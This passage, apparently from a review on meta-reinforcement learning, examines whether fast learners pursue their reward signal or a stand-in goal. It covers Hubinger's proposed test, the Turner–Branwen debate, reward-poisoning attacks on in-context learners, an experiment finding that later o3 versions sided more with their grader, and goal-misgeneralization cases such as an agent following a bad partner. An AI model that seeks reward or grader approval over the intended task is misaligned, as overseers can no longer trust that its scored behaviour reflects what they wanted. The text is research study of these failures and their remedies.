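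Xiong and colleagues explain why a network with frozen weights may never learn an unfamiliar task, even with unlimited experience. The network might fail to represent the task in its hidden state, or its weights might produce the wrong output from a hidden state that never occurred in training.

Changing the weights helped in every case, but the comparison is uneven because the updated agents had much more practice on the new task than the frozen ones, which adapted within a few episodes. Even with that practice, updated RL² reached only 0.52 in the new quarter and 0.39 on a new body. In both cases, an agent trained from scratch did better than one that had first trained on something else, so earlier training can hinder new learning as well as speed it up.

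MAML's score of 0.00 shows another way this can happen. Its weights could change, but outer training had shaped how it explored, and it kept searching where goals had been in training. It never came near a goal in the new quarter, so it received no reward that could have corrected this.

Animals are closer to the agents with changeable weights, since their synapses keep changing throughout life. A frozen network given a new kind of task is therefore a poor model of how an animal adjusts to a new environment over years, but a better model of the animal's first few minutes there.

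### How far broader training moves the limit

The agents in Xiong's experiments had trained on narrow ranges, such as one quarter of a circle or one band of speeds. A natural remedy is to train agents on so many kinds of task that few are unfamiliar. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was the first large test of this approach. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the agent's single-player version trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks, each combining a landscape, a set of objects, a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet.

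The researchers set aside 1,000 tasks for testing, and the agent improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of them. It had trained with at most six attempts per task, but it kept improving when given up to thirteen. Lange and Sprekeler's networks, by contrast, coped badly with lifetimes of unfamiliar length. One likely reason for the difference is that the Adaptive Agent's lifetimes varied during training, from one attempt to six. It was also a far larger network with a better memory.

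To measure the effect of task variety, the researchers compared the full pool with a smaller one of 200 million tasks. Agents of the same size scored higher after training on the full pool. The difference was greatest among the lowest scores, and larger networks benefited more.

The 1,000 test tasks were new, but they came from the same generator as the training tasks. The 30 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, and on which they compared the agent with people, were a somewhat harder test. On most of these the agent kept pace with the human players, but on a few it failed where people succeeded. In one of them, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arose among the generated tasks. Billions of tasks had widened the agent's range without covering every kind of problem inside the same simulated world. (The reverse also happened. People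 failed at some tasks that the agent solved, probably because they demanded fine control, and the human players had to put up with a lagging display.)

Language models start with a much wider background. The table gives the success rates of an 8-billion-weight version of Lin and colleagues' model on its third attempt at puzzles from the two games it had not trained on.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
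|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Reward for single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Reward over three attempts | 0.55 | 0.59 |

All three versions of the model could read their earlier attempts. Training on single attempts helped in the maze but slightly reduced success at Mastermind, where a player has to combine clues from several guesses. Training over whole lifetimes improved performance at both. After failing the maze once, the lifetime-trained model visited an average of 4.7 new places in its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the model trained on single attempts and 1.6 for the original model.

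This transfer to different games goes well beyond transfer to a new quarter of a circle, but the games were more familiar to the model than the ant's body was to an agent trained only on the half-cheetah. One of the training games was Wordle, which, like Mastermind, asks the player to find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The original model had also learned from a large amount of text, which very likely included descriptions of mazes and of Mastermind. The experiment shows that outer training can teach a model to use what it knows better in a new setting, but it doesn't measure how the model would do in a setting it knew nothing about.

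Robot control is a stricter test, because agents usually learn it from scratch. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects on a table. In its hardest standard version, agents train on 45 kinds of task and are tested on five new ones. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that new kinds of task remained difficult for every method tested, although more varied training helped. Its agents had the added difficulty of learning from stored recordings. Agents trained this way can mistake the habits of whoever produced the recordings for features of the task, as Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

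A task can be new because the environment works differently or because the reward is for something else. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separately varied how the cells of a 9-by-9 grid were connected and how much reward each one gave. Training on more layouts or more reward patterns helped an RL²-style agent with unfamiliar ones, but the agent came close to its training performance only when both had varied widely during training.

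They then trained agents to control a simulated walking robot. The robot's proportions, joints and motors, and the friction of the ground, varied across 10,000 versions, but the reward was always for walking forwards. The researchers tested the agents with new bodies and, in some cases, new rewards. The standard agent coped with new bodies but failed to adapt when the reward was for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. Outer training had taught it to adapt to different bodies, but because the reward was for the same thing in every training lifetime, it had never needed to work out its objective from its rewards.

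Grigsby and colleagues also built a hybrid that can follow rewards in two modes, one of which is the standard one. During training, it also practises a wide range of artificial objectives that need no designer-supplied rewards. In a new task, the second mode estimates which of these objectives best explains the rewards received so far, then pursues that objective. In this mode, the hybrid learned to follow the three new rewards and kept improving long after the two episodes that made up a lifetime in training. But it did noticeably worse on forward walking than in the standard mode.

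On Meta-World's five new manipulation tasks, the hybrid failed in both modes. The researchers then added an easier goal to all 50 kinds of task, a reward for moving the robot's gripper to a hidden point that the agent already had the skill to reach. In the second mode, the agent found the point more and more often over repeated episodes. In the standard mode, it stayed near chance, even though it received the new reward as an input.

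## Does the fast learner pursue the reward signal it receives?

Some fast learners ignore their reward signal, as Grigsby and colleagues' standard agents mostly did when rewarded for reaching a hidden point. Others depend on it, like the bandit networks that can only guess without it. A learner that depends on the signal may be pursuing it or only using it as evidence about something else.

### One word for three things

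When the RL² agent reaches the target in a maze, "reward" can mean the event itself, the reward signal (the number 1 in the agent's next input), or the training reward (the same number when the outer algorithm uses it to adjust the weights).

During outer training the three always occur together. An agent that pursues the target and an agent that pursues a 1 in its input take the same path through the maze and earn the same score, so outer training does not favor either.

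After training, an experimenter can separate reaching the target from the reward signal in the agent's input. An agent that pursues the target will keep going there even if its input stays at 0 when it arrives, while one that pursues the signal will go wherever its input shows a 1. The training reward no longer exists once the weights are frozen, but an agent could still do whatever it believes would have earned a high score in training. To do that, it needs some idea of how its training worked. A language model that has read about machine learning might form such an idea, but a network with 48 memory units trained on bandit tasks cannot form one.

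### Changing the signal after training

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed a direct test. Experimenters train an agent that receives its previous reward as part of each observation, then alter the observed reward after training. They measure how well the agent does by the original reward and by the altered one. The agent should have memory so it can keep track of reward over many steps.

The test uses a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization* between two ways a training objective can shape a learned goal. Training can write the goal into the weights (internalization), or it can produce weights that direct the agent to pursue whatever its information about the world identifies as the objective (modeling). Suppose an agent was trained to reach a door, and its input now shows a reward of 1 in an empty corner and 0 at the door. An agent that has internalized the goal should keep going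 to the door, or become confused and do badly at both reaching the door and collecting the displayed reward. An agent that takes its goal from the signal should go to the corner.

Hubinger suggested two agents for comparison, one that receives no reward information and one that is shown in advance the reward for each available action. The second could do perfectly in training by always choosing the action with the largest number, and it would presumably keep doing so after someone altered the numbers. Hubinger also suggested passing the reward through a fixed random network before the agent sees it. A large number in the input might then mean a small reward, so an agent could not learn to do well just by favoring large numbers.

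No published experiment appears to have run this test on a meta-RL agent. Grigsby and colleagues came close with their walking robots, although they changed the real reward along with the signal. The standard agents' failure to follow the new rewards is what internalization predicts, since in training the signal had never told them what to do. In a bandit, the better arm changes from one lifetime to the next and only the signal reveals it. The result of Hubinger's test would therefore probably depend on the task distribution. Outer training teaches a network to use the signal when the signal contains something the network needs and cannot find out in another way. (Even then the lesson can be incomplete, and at least one trained agent has carried on with a learned habit while its reward signal was negative.)

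### Why a bandit cannot settle it

Suppose an experimenter runs Hubinger's test on a network trained on linked machines, where one arm wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. The left arm is the better one, but the experimenter inverts the reward signal, so the network's input is 0 after a win and 1 after a loss. The network settles on the right arm, which gives more 1s, and wins about 25 times in 100 pulls instead of 75. By Hubinger's criteria, it has dropped the old reward and pursued the new one.

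But a learner that pursued only real payouts would have done the same. It cannot observe the payouts, and a machine with inverted signals and the good arm on the left produces the same signals, with the same probabilities, as one with accurate signals and the good arm on the right. No learner could tell the two machines apart, so any competent one will choose the right-hand arm on both, whether it pursues the signal itself or uses it as evidence of the payouts.

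The experimenter needs a second cue. Suppose that during training the machine also drops a visible coin exactly when the signal is 1. After training, the left arm drops a coin 75% of the time but produces a signal of 1 only 25% of the time, and the right arm does the reverse. A learner that pursues coins should choose the left arm, and one that pursues the signal should choose the right.

This result could still be misleading, because if the signal was all the network needed in training, it may never have learned to recognize a coin. It would then choose the right arm because it had no other cue to follow. The experimenter can check this by removing the signal. If the network still finds the better arm, it can learn from coins alone. Outer training can also teach the network to learn from either cue by randomly leaving out one or the other.

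The experimenter should also test many networks, because the outer objective doesn't determine the answer. Bayes-optimality fixes a learner's choices only for histories that can occur in the task distribution, and in training the coin and the signal always matched. Two networks could both be optimal throughout training but choose different arms when the coin and the signal differ in the test.

### Altering the prediction error

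Wang and colleagues' theory of the prefrontal cortex requires the prefrontal network to receive information about recent rewards. This information doesn't have to be a number that stands for reward, and could instead come from the taste of juice or from dopamine. If dopamine provides it, then dopamine both adjusts synapses slowly and supplies information to a network that learns quickly through its activity. In simulation 6 of their study, they tested this version by giving the part of their model that chooses actions the reward prediction error in place of the reward. The model performed about as well as before on the tasks from the first five simulations.

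They then simulated an experiment on rats by Colin Stopper and colleagues. The rats chose between a safe lever that always gave a little food and a risky lever that sometimes gave a lot. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as a lever delivered food, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave none, the rats chose it more often. Wang and colleagues describe these interventions as optogenetic, meaning they use light to control neurons.

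In the simulation, the safe lever gave a reward of 1, and the risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.125 or 0.5, fixed for each lifetime. The risky lever's reward thus averaged 0.5 or 2 per pull. The network had to pull each lever five times and then made 20 free choices. After about 67,000 training lifetimes, the researchers froze the weights and changed the prediction error in three separate tests. They subtracted 4 when the risky lever gave a reward, subtracted 1 when the network chose the safe lever, or added 1 when the risky lever gave no reward. The network's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats' choices.

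The sizes of these changes help explain the shifts. If the network expects 2 from the risky lever and its later expectations do not change, a win gives a prediction error of 4 − 2 = +2 and a failure gives 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting 4 from the error after a win also gives −2, so the network receives the same number after a win as after a failure. Subtracting 1 makes the safe lever's reward look like no reward, and adding 1 makes a failure of the risky lever look like a small reward.

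Since the weights were frozen, the altered signal could affect choices only through the network's activity. This suggests a second possible explanation for the results of dopamine experiments. On the standard theory, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses behind the last action, whereas in the simulation it gives the network false information about reward, to which the network responds sensibly. When the risky lever was worth 2 per pull, each switch to the safe lever reduced the reward by 1 on average.

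The simulation can't show whether the network was pursuing the signal. The part that chose actions received only the current state, its last action and the prediction error, so the prediction error was its only cue about reward. A learner pursuing food and one pursuing positive prediction errors would both have switched.

The rats had a second cue, the taste of the food, yet they still turned away from a lever that fed them. But a rat's synapses can change, and the stimulation may have changed them, in which case it acted as a false training reward rather than a false signal. The result therefore doesn't establish that dopamine mattered more to the rats than food. The mouse experiments of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that dopamine signals reward.

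### Learning from poisoned rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies how much harm a false reward signal can do and whether outer training can protect a learner from it. It uses the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which reads a record of past actions and rewards in a task and chooses the next action. Unlike RL², DPT is not trained to maximize reward. The researchers know the best action in every training task, and outer training teaches the model to predict that action from the record, using the rewards only as evidence.

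One set of experiments used bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average reward was between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. On a random 40% of pulls, an attacker added a positive or negative amount to the reward shown to the model, with a separate amount for each arm. The attacker was trained to minimize the model's real reward, with a penalty for making its changes too large. For example, if it subtracts 1 on those pulls from the reward shown for an arm with a real average of 0.8, the average reward shown for that arm drops to 0.4, and an arm with an average of 0.6 looks better.

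The table gives the regret, the real reward lost over 500 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. Choosing at random would lose about 167. Each algorithm faced attackers trained to exploit it.

| Learner | Honest rewards | 40% of rewards poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT trained against poisoning | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB variant designed to resist false rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |

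Poisoning made the DPT's loss about five times as large, and it hurt hand-designed algorithms even more. The DPT followed the false reports although no reward had ever adjusted its weights. It had learned to pick the best arm, and high rewards had always indicated a good arm. Its mistakes are therefore no evidence that it pursued high reports for their own sake.

To protect the model, the researchers trained it together with 200 attackers, each working on a different bandit. After every round, the attackers improved their attacks, and the model was trained to pick the truly best arm from the poisoned record. Its loss under attack fell from 59.4 to 24.2, and its loss with unpoisoned rewards rose only slightly. The attackers in the test came from separate training runs, so the model had not been trained against them.

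Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the model has learned which reports are plausible and corrects for the attack. Suppose an arm pays 0.8 on average and an attacker subtracts 1.5 from 40% of its reports. The reports form a large cluster around 0.8 and a smaller one around −0.7. No arm in this task distribution would produce two clusters without an attack, so a learner that has encountered such attacks can rely on the larger one.

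The trained model did no better than the original against random changes to the rewards. The trained model's regret was 88.1 against an attacker that adjusted its changes to the model's earlier pulls. Training against attackers of that kind reduced this to 37.1 but raised the regret with unaltered rewards to 21.3. In a small grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the protected model also earned less than the original when the rewards were unaltered. The original earned 307 per episode with unaltered rewards and 144 under attack, while the protected model earned 267 and 242.

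These experiments separate the reward signal from the outer objective during training, which ordinary meta-RL never does. A learner that pursued high reported rewards would have chosen the arms the attackers made look best. The protected model often passed up high reports and chose arms with high true rewards, at least under the kinds of attack it was trained on. Outer training can therefore produce a learner that treats its reward signal as fallible evidence, but here it did so by including lifetimes in which trusting the signal was a mistake.

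### Turner, Branwen and the meaning of "target"

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against an assumption many people in AI safety had made, that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward would come to want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. An agent never faces that choice in an ordinary bandit, where the task is to get reward.

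Turner's main argument is that a reward update strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The update strengthens abilities such as recognizing trash and gripping it. If nothing in the network represented the button, the update doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. The robot may later discover what the button does, but by then its goal is to collect trash. This gives it a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

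One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects if the goal is always the only red object. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Turner also points out that evolution did not produce animals that try to maximize inclusive fitness.

Turner allows for an exception relevant to meta-RL. If an agent trains on a broad mixture of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens only its own skills, but thoughts about reward could be useful in all of them. A bandit network is in a similar position, because the better arm keeps changing and only the reward signal means the same thing in every lifetime. Turner adds that this training selects equally for doing the rewarded activities.

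In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will get more reward by doing what it expects will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that the agent's early experience may not distinguish the two. If the agent comes to care about the task first, he argued, it may later avoid the situations that would teach it to care about reward.

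Wei Dai described how an agent that receives reward as an input, as in meta-RL, might come to pursue it. A curious agent notices that a number in its input depends on its behaviour and considers trying to increase it. Even if it decides against this, a small change to its weights would reverse the decision and bring in more reward, so training should push it that way. Quintin Pope replied that the outer algorithm strengthens only what the agent has tried, so it cannot make a change just because that change would lead to more reward. In a bandit task, though, even an untrained network will sometimes repeat an arm after a high reward, and outer training can strengthen that tendency. Turner replied that being able to predict reward does not yet amount to wanting it.

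In September 2023 Turner added a note to the essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly from the rewards it has received. The outer algorithm in RL² is one of these methods. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued in an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, that the essay's claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a fast learner of a different kind.

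Branwen's example compares two networks on a two-armed bandit. One has no input, and training teaches it to pull the left arm. If the good arm moves to the right, this network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its weights. The other is a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and was trained on bandits whose good arm sometimes moves. When the good arm moves to the right, this network pulls left perhaps five more times without success and then switches to the right, with its weights frozen throughout.

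A Bayesian calculation can produce this delay. Suppose the arms pay 75% and 25% of the time, and the learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the left arm is still the good one. Each loss on the left arm triples the odds that the good arm has moved. After four losses the odds still favour the left arm, 99 to 81, but after five they favour the right, 243 to 99. This ignores the chance that the good arm moves again in the meantime. Branwen concludes that an outer algorithm with no concept of reward as a goal has produced a learner whose target is reward.

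The example shows that a learner need not share the limits of the algorithm that trained it. But the task is a bandit, so it can't show whether the learner pursues the signal or the payout behind it. Branwen also points out that a one-line program could replace the trained network by keeping the same arm while recent rewards add up to enough and switching otherwise. Both the program and the network reliably get payouts when the good arm moves, and in that sense both pursue them, but neither has been tested on Turner's choice between the reward and the task.

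The two also disagree about agents that plan. Turner accepts that a system would optimize reward if it searched through possible futures and ranked them by the reward itself. The dispute is over programs like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead and using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner argues that these learned estimates mostly determine which moves the program chooses, and that they may reflect something merely correlated with winning. Branwen replies that a longer search reaches more finished games, where the actual result replaces the estimate, so the errors eventually disappear. Similarly, the target of a fast learner that plans depends on how it scores its plans and on whether it looks far enough ahead to correct a misleading score.

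Researchers can give a language model something close to Turner's choice, because it can have beliefs about what its training rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, the system that scores its answers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and the model's developer preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then measured how much more often a copy used a given style when it believed that the grader favoured it. They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with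 the grader more, while their preferences among other authorities changed less. Whether a late version kept a promise also depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, the researchers tested another model before and after training it to exploit flaws in its grading, and the difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

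This experiment concerns the training reward, because the model's beliefs were about what its grader rewards and it received no reward signal during the test. Højmark and colleagues do not try to determine whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws finer distinctions, such as between an AI that cares only about the reward that follows its current action and one that wants developers to select it for use, even if it has to give up reward. The o3 result fits poorly with a broad reading of Turner's argument, because more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. But o3 had learned from a vast amount of text before that training, and Turner explicitly did not analyse the effect of such a starting point.

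## When the fast learner pursues a stand-in for reward

A stand-in goal, or proxy, is a target that correlates with reward during outer training, such as the red objects in the mazes with red doors. At least one fast learner kept pursuing a stand-in after it stopped leading to reward, even though the agent received its rewards as an input. Such an agent seems well placed to detect the change, because its reward signal falls.

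### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use that agent as their main example. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent received correct feedback in training but its behaviour in a new situation achieves an unintended goal, even though it is capable of achieving the intended one. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well much faster than an agent starting from scratch. The network doesn't have to represent the goal internally or search for ways to reach it.

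In goal misgeneralization, the rewards are right but fit more than one goal. This differs from specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the agent exploits their mistake.

The capability condition excludes failures caused by simple incompetence. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

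### Following a bad guide

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes a DeepMind project to train a network to learn by watching others. The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The landscape and the order changed in every episode, and the agent had to find out the order for itself. The first sphere it visited always earned a reward of 1. After that, each correct sphere earned 1 and each wrong one earned −1. The reverse order also counted as correct, so with five spheres, two of the 24 possible circuits were correct and a random guess had a one in twelve chance of being right.

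The task was much easier with a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order and visited the spheres correctly. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier and longer account by the same team, reports that the partner appeared and disappeared at random, on average between 2 and 40 times in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that could only follow would earn little while the partner was away, so outer training favoured agents that remembered the order.

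In most respects this was RL²-style meta-reinforcement learning. The network had a recurrent memory of 512 units and received the previous step's reward as an input. Each episode was a whole lifetime, and the weights were frozen during tests. Unusually, the network was also trained to predict the partner's position. Without this task, agents ignored the partner and scored nothing. The agent was never rewarded directly for following the partner.

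The trained agent learned quickly from a good partner. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit it completed went in the direction the partner had shown, although the other direction earned just as much reward.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this partner, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, and kept losing reward. Over 100 runs, its average score was far worse than a random policy's. Moving at random or standing still usually earns 0 or 1, but an agent that follows such a partner through ten spheres earns 1 at the first and loses 1 at each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

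The original team had run similar tests. In one episode, the partner visited the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong order, and the agent followed it. In another, the partner used a wrong order from the start and disappeared halfway through, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone.

It is less clear whether the agent met the capability condition. It could reach any sphere it headed for, but it failed to solve the task when the team tested it without a partner. Perhaps it could not have found the right order by itself. The condition depends on whether a little retraining would have been enough, which these tests don't show. Still, a lack of ability can't explain the losses, because the agent could have stopped visiting spheres, as agents trained without a partner learned to do.

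### Why outer training allowed it

Every partner in training was reliable. If the agent lost a point while following one, the cause was its own mistake, such as brushing against the wrong sphere. The best response was to keep following, since an agent that left its partner after a bad reward would have had to search for the order of spheres that the partner was already showing it. Outer training would therefore have weakened any habit of abandoning partners that appeared by chance.

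The reward signal was also mostly redundant while the partner was visible, because the partner's route already showed the order. But in simulation 6 of the prefrontal study, the altered signal was the network's only evidence about reward, and the network followed it.

The team had also designed the training to keep the agent dependent. In a small, flat world with four spheres, agents went through several stages. They learned to follow, then to remember the order, and finally to do without the partner. In the last stage they tried out orders, used the rewards to find the right one, and then ran the circuit more efficiently than the partner did. The team wanted good imitators, so it prevented this stage with a curriculum based on the measure

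CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the partner's score, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the partner is present throughout, for the first half only, or never. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, one that also remembers scores about 1, and one that doesn't need the partner scores about 0. The curriculum made the worlds larger and more difficult when the measure rose above 0.85, and easier when it fell below 0.75. As a result, copying always paid better than exploring alone.

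The four-sphere agents show that a network of this design can learn to use its rewards as evidence about the order. The final agent received the same input, but its training gave it much less reason to treat that input as evidence.

### A false belief or a different goal?

Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. An agent would behave the same way if it wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and was certain that its partner knew that order.

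An agent would fail to recover from a bad partner only if it were completely certain that the partner was good. Suppose clumsiness makes it lose a point at 5% of the spheres it visits with a good partner, while with a bad partner it loses a point at every sphere after the first. Each lost point then multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by 20. If those odds started at one to a million, five lost points in a row would raise them to 3.2 to 1. But an agent that never met a bad partner in training may assign that possibility zero probability and never recover, like the bandit player that considered only payoff rates of 25% and 75%.

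In the tests with wrong demonstrations, the agent kept to the wrong route after the bad partner disappeared, so it was not just trying to stay close to the partner. It could have held a false belief about the order, but it could also have had the goal of reproducing whatever the partner had shown.

The episode in which the partner changed its order is harder to explain as a false belief. The agent had already earned points with the right order, and in other episodes it kept using that order after its partner disappeared. This time it followed the partner into the wrong order. An agent that trusted its partner completely would have to conclude that the right order had changed, which never happened within a training episode, but neither did a partner making systematic mistakes. Bayes's rule can't be used to choose between explanations that all had a probability of zero. The result is therefore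 only slight evidence that following the partner was a goal, and it comes from a plot of a single episode.

A better test would give the agent a reason to leave its partner without contradicting what it believes about the order. For example, the partner could demonstrate the right circuit several times and then walk away from all the spheres. An agent that pursued reward would continue the circuit it had learned, while one whose goal was to follow would go after the partner. The walk would have to be long, because an agent that trusted its partner might at first expect it to be heading for a sphere. A very slow partner would provide a similar test, since an agent that pursued reward and knew the order should overtake it.

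Researchers could also pair a bad partner with one of the four-sphere agents that had learned to find the order alone. If that agent still followed the partner, the reason could not be that it was unable to find the order itself.

Retraining the original agent with a few bad partners would be less informative. If it then stopped following bad partners, we couldn't tell whether the training had corrected a belief or replaced a goal, because both depend on the same weights.

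Another approach is to examine the hidden state. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the network's memory that indicated whether the partner was present, and another that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere earned a reward. A similar analysis could test whether the hidden state also contains information that the partner was wrong. If it did and the agent followed anyway, ignorance would be a poor explanation. But the network might not use that information. Mikulik and colleagues could recover a Bayesian agent's tallies even from untrained networks, which had not learned to use them.

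The network may also have no separate belief and goal. In training, copying the partner and repeating the same actions once the partner was gone was enough to score well. A network could follow this rule without representing either the right order or a goal of following the partner. The most important question would then be whether any evidence within a lifetime can make it stop following.

The original team is also unsure whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or simply a path across the landscape. To find out, the team suggests moving the spheres when the partner disappears while keeping their order the same.

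### A stand-in learned from ten examples

In the sphere task, the slow process taught the agent to rely on a stand-in. A fast learner can also acquire one within a single lifetime. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about simple sums. Each sum had exactly two unknowns, such as *j* and *o* in *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, a computer asked for the two values and then gave the answer. Gopher's weights did not change, so it had to learn the task from the prompt.

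The model did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. When a sum had no unknowns, it tended to ask an unnecessary question. Given 6 + 2, for instance, it asked for the value of 6, even though the prompt had stated that the computer provides the answer when it knows all the values. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

Whether this case counts as a failure depends on which objective we compare the behaviour with. The model did not do what the prompt's writers wanted. But its outer training had mostly rewarded it for predicting how a text continues, and another question is a reasonable prediction after ten dialogues that all begin with one, so the model may have been doing what that training selected for. The sphere agent failed even by the objective of its outer training, because following the bad partner reduced the reward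 that training had increased.

Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples don't show how common it is. The sphere agent is better evidence on that question because its makers built it for another purpose.

### Making the stand-in fail during training

Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesize that training the agent with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, could teach it whom to copy and when to explore alone. Noisy partners might not be enough, because the agent already coped with them. It could work out and remember the right order when up to 30% of the partner's movements were random, although it had never met such noise in training. A noisy partner still heads for the right spheres, so it doesn't teach the agent about partners that head for the wrong ones.

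Results from other tasks support this idea. Training with false rewards made Sasnauskas and colleagues' model rely less on its reward signal. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect of training in a game where agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields and gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. Varying the coin's position in training likewise corrected Langosco and colleagues' coin-seeking agent, although that agent had nothing to learn within a lifetime.

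Another possible remedy is to let the weights keep changing after training, so that low rewards can correct the agent. This can be slow, and the agent can do damage before it learns. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at cutting, it usually removed them all, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that no trees grew back once all were gone, the agent could not recover.

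### Searching for the situations that matter

Training may not correct an agent that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal if the stand-in rarely fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose that the total reward in each training level lies between 0 and 1, and that the stand-in and the intended goal require different behaviour in a share α of the levels. An agent that always pursues the stand-in can do perfectly in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it may well stop at the agent with the wrong goal.

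With α = 0.001, that agent loses at most 0.001 per level in training. If it later meets only levels where the two goals conflict, and loses more than half the available reward in each, its average loss is over 500 times as large as in training.

The remedy they propose is based on regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy), measured separately in each level:

G(π, θ) = max_{π′} V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

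Here π is the agent's policy, θ is a level, and V is the expected total reward. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in them. An agent that pursues a stand-in for reward has high regret in exactly those levels where doing so earns much less reward than the best policy would, so the adversary will choose them even if they are rare.

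In theory, if the agent can see everything about each level, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed a regret of at most ε in any level, and it will perform nearly as well as possible on whatever mixture of those levels it meets later.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three maze games with a simulated mouse. In the first, the mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner, so the corner was a stand-in. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible was a good strategy there, but it wasted time in the test levels, which had ten keys and three chests. The share of training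 levels that distinguished the true goal from the stand-in ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels taught agents the intended goal only when about 10% of levels in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game, separated that goal from the stand-in. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which also made edited copies of useful levels and had access to the best possible score in each, was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did.

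Developers usually don't know the best possible score. When the same method estimated it from the agent's highest score so far in each level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent rarely got a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how much better the agent could have done there, and the adversary neglected those levels even though they were the ones that mattered.

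These agents saw the whole maze and had no memory, so they were not fast learners. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that must discover which task it is in. Suppose even the best sphere-visiting agent loses 10 points in a world without a partner while it searches for the order. Training then cannot reduce the worst-case regret below 10. If the agent also loses 8 points in another world by following a bad partner for too long, minimax-regret training gives it no incentive to correct this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the rule could address the problem.

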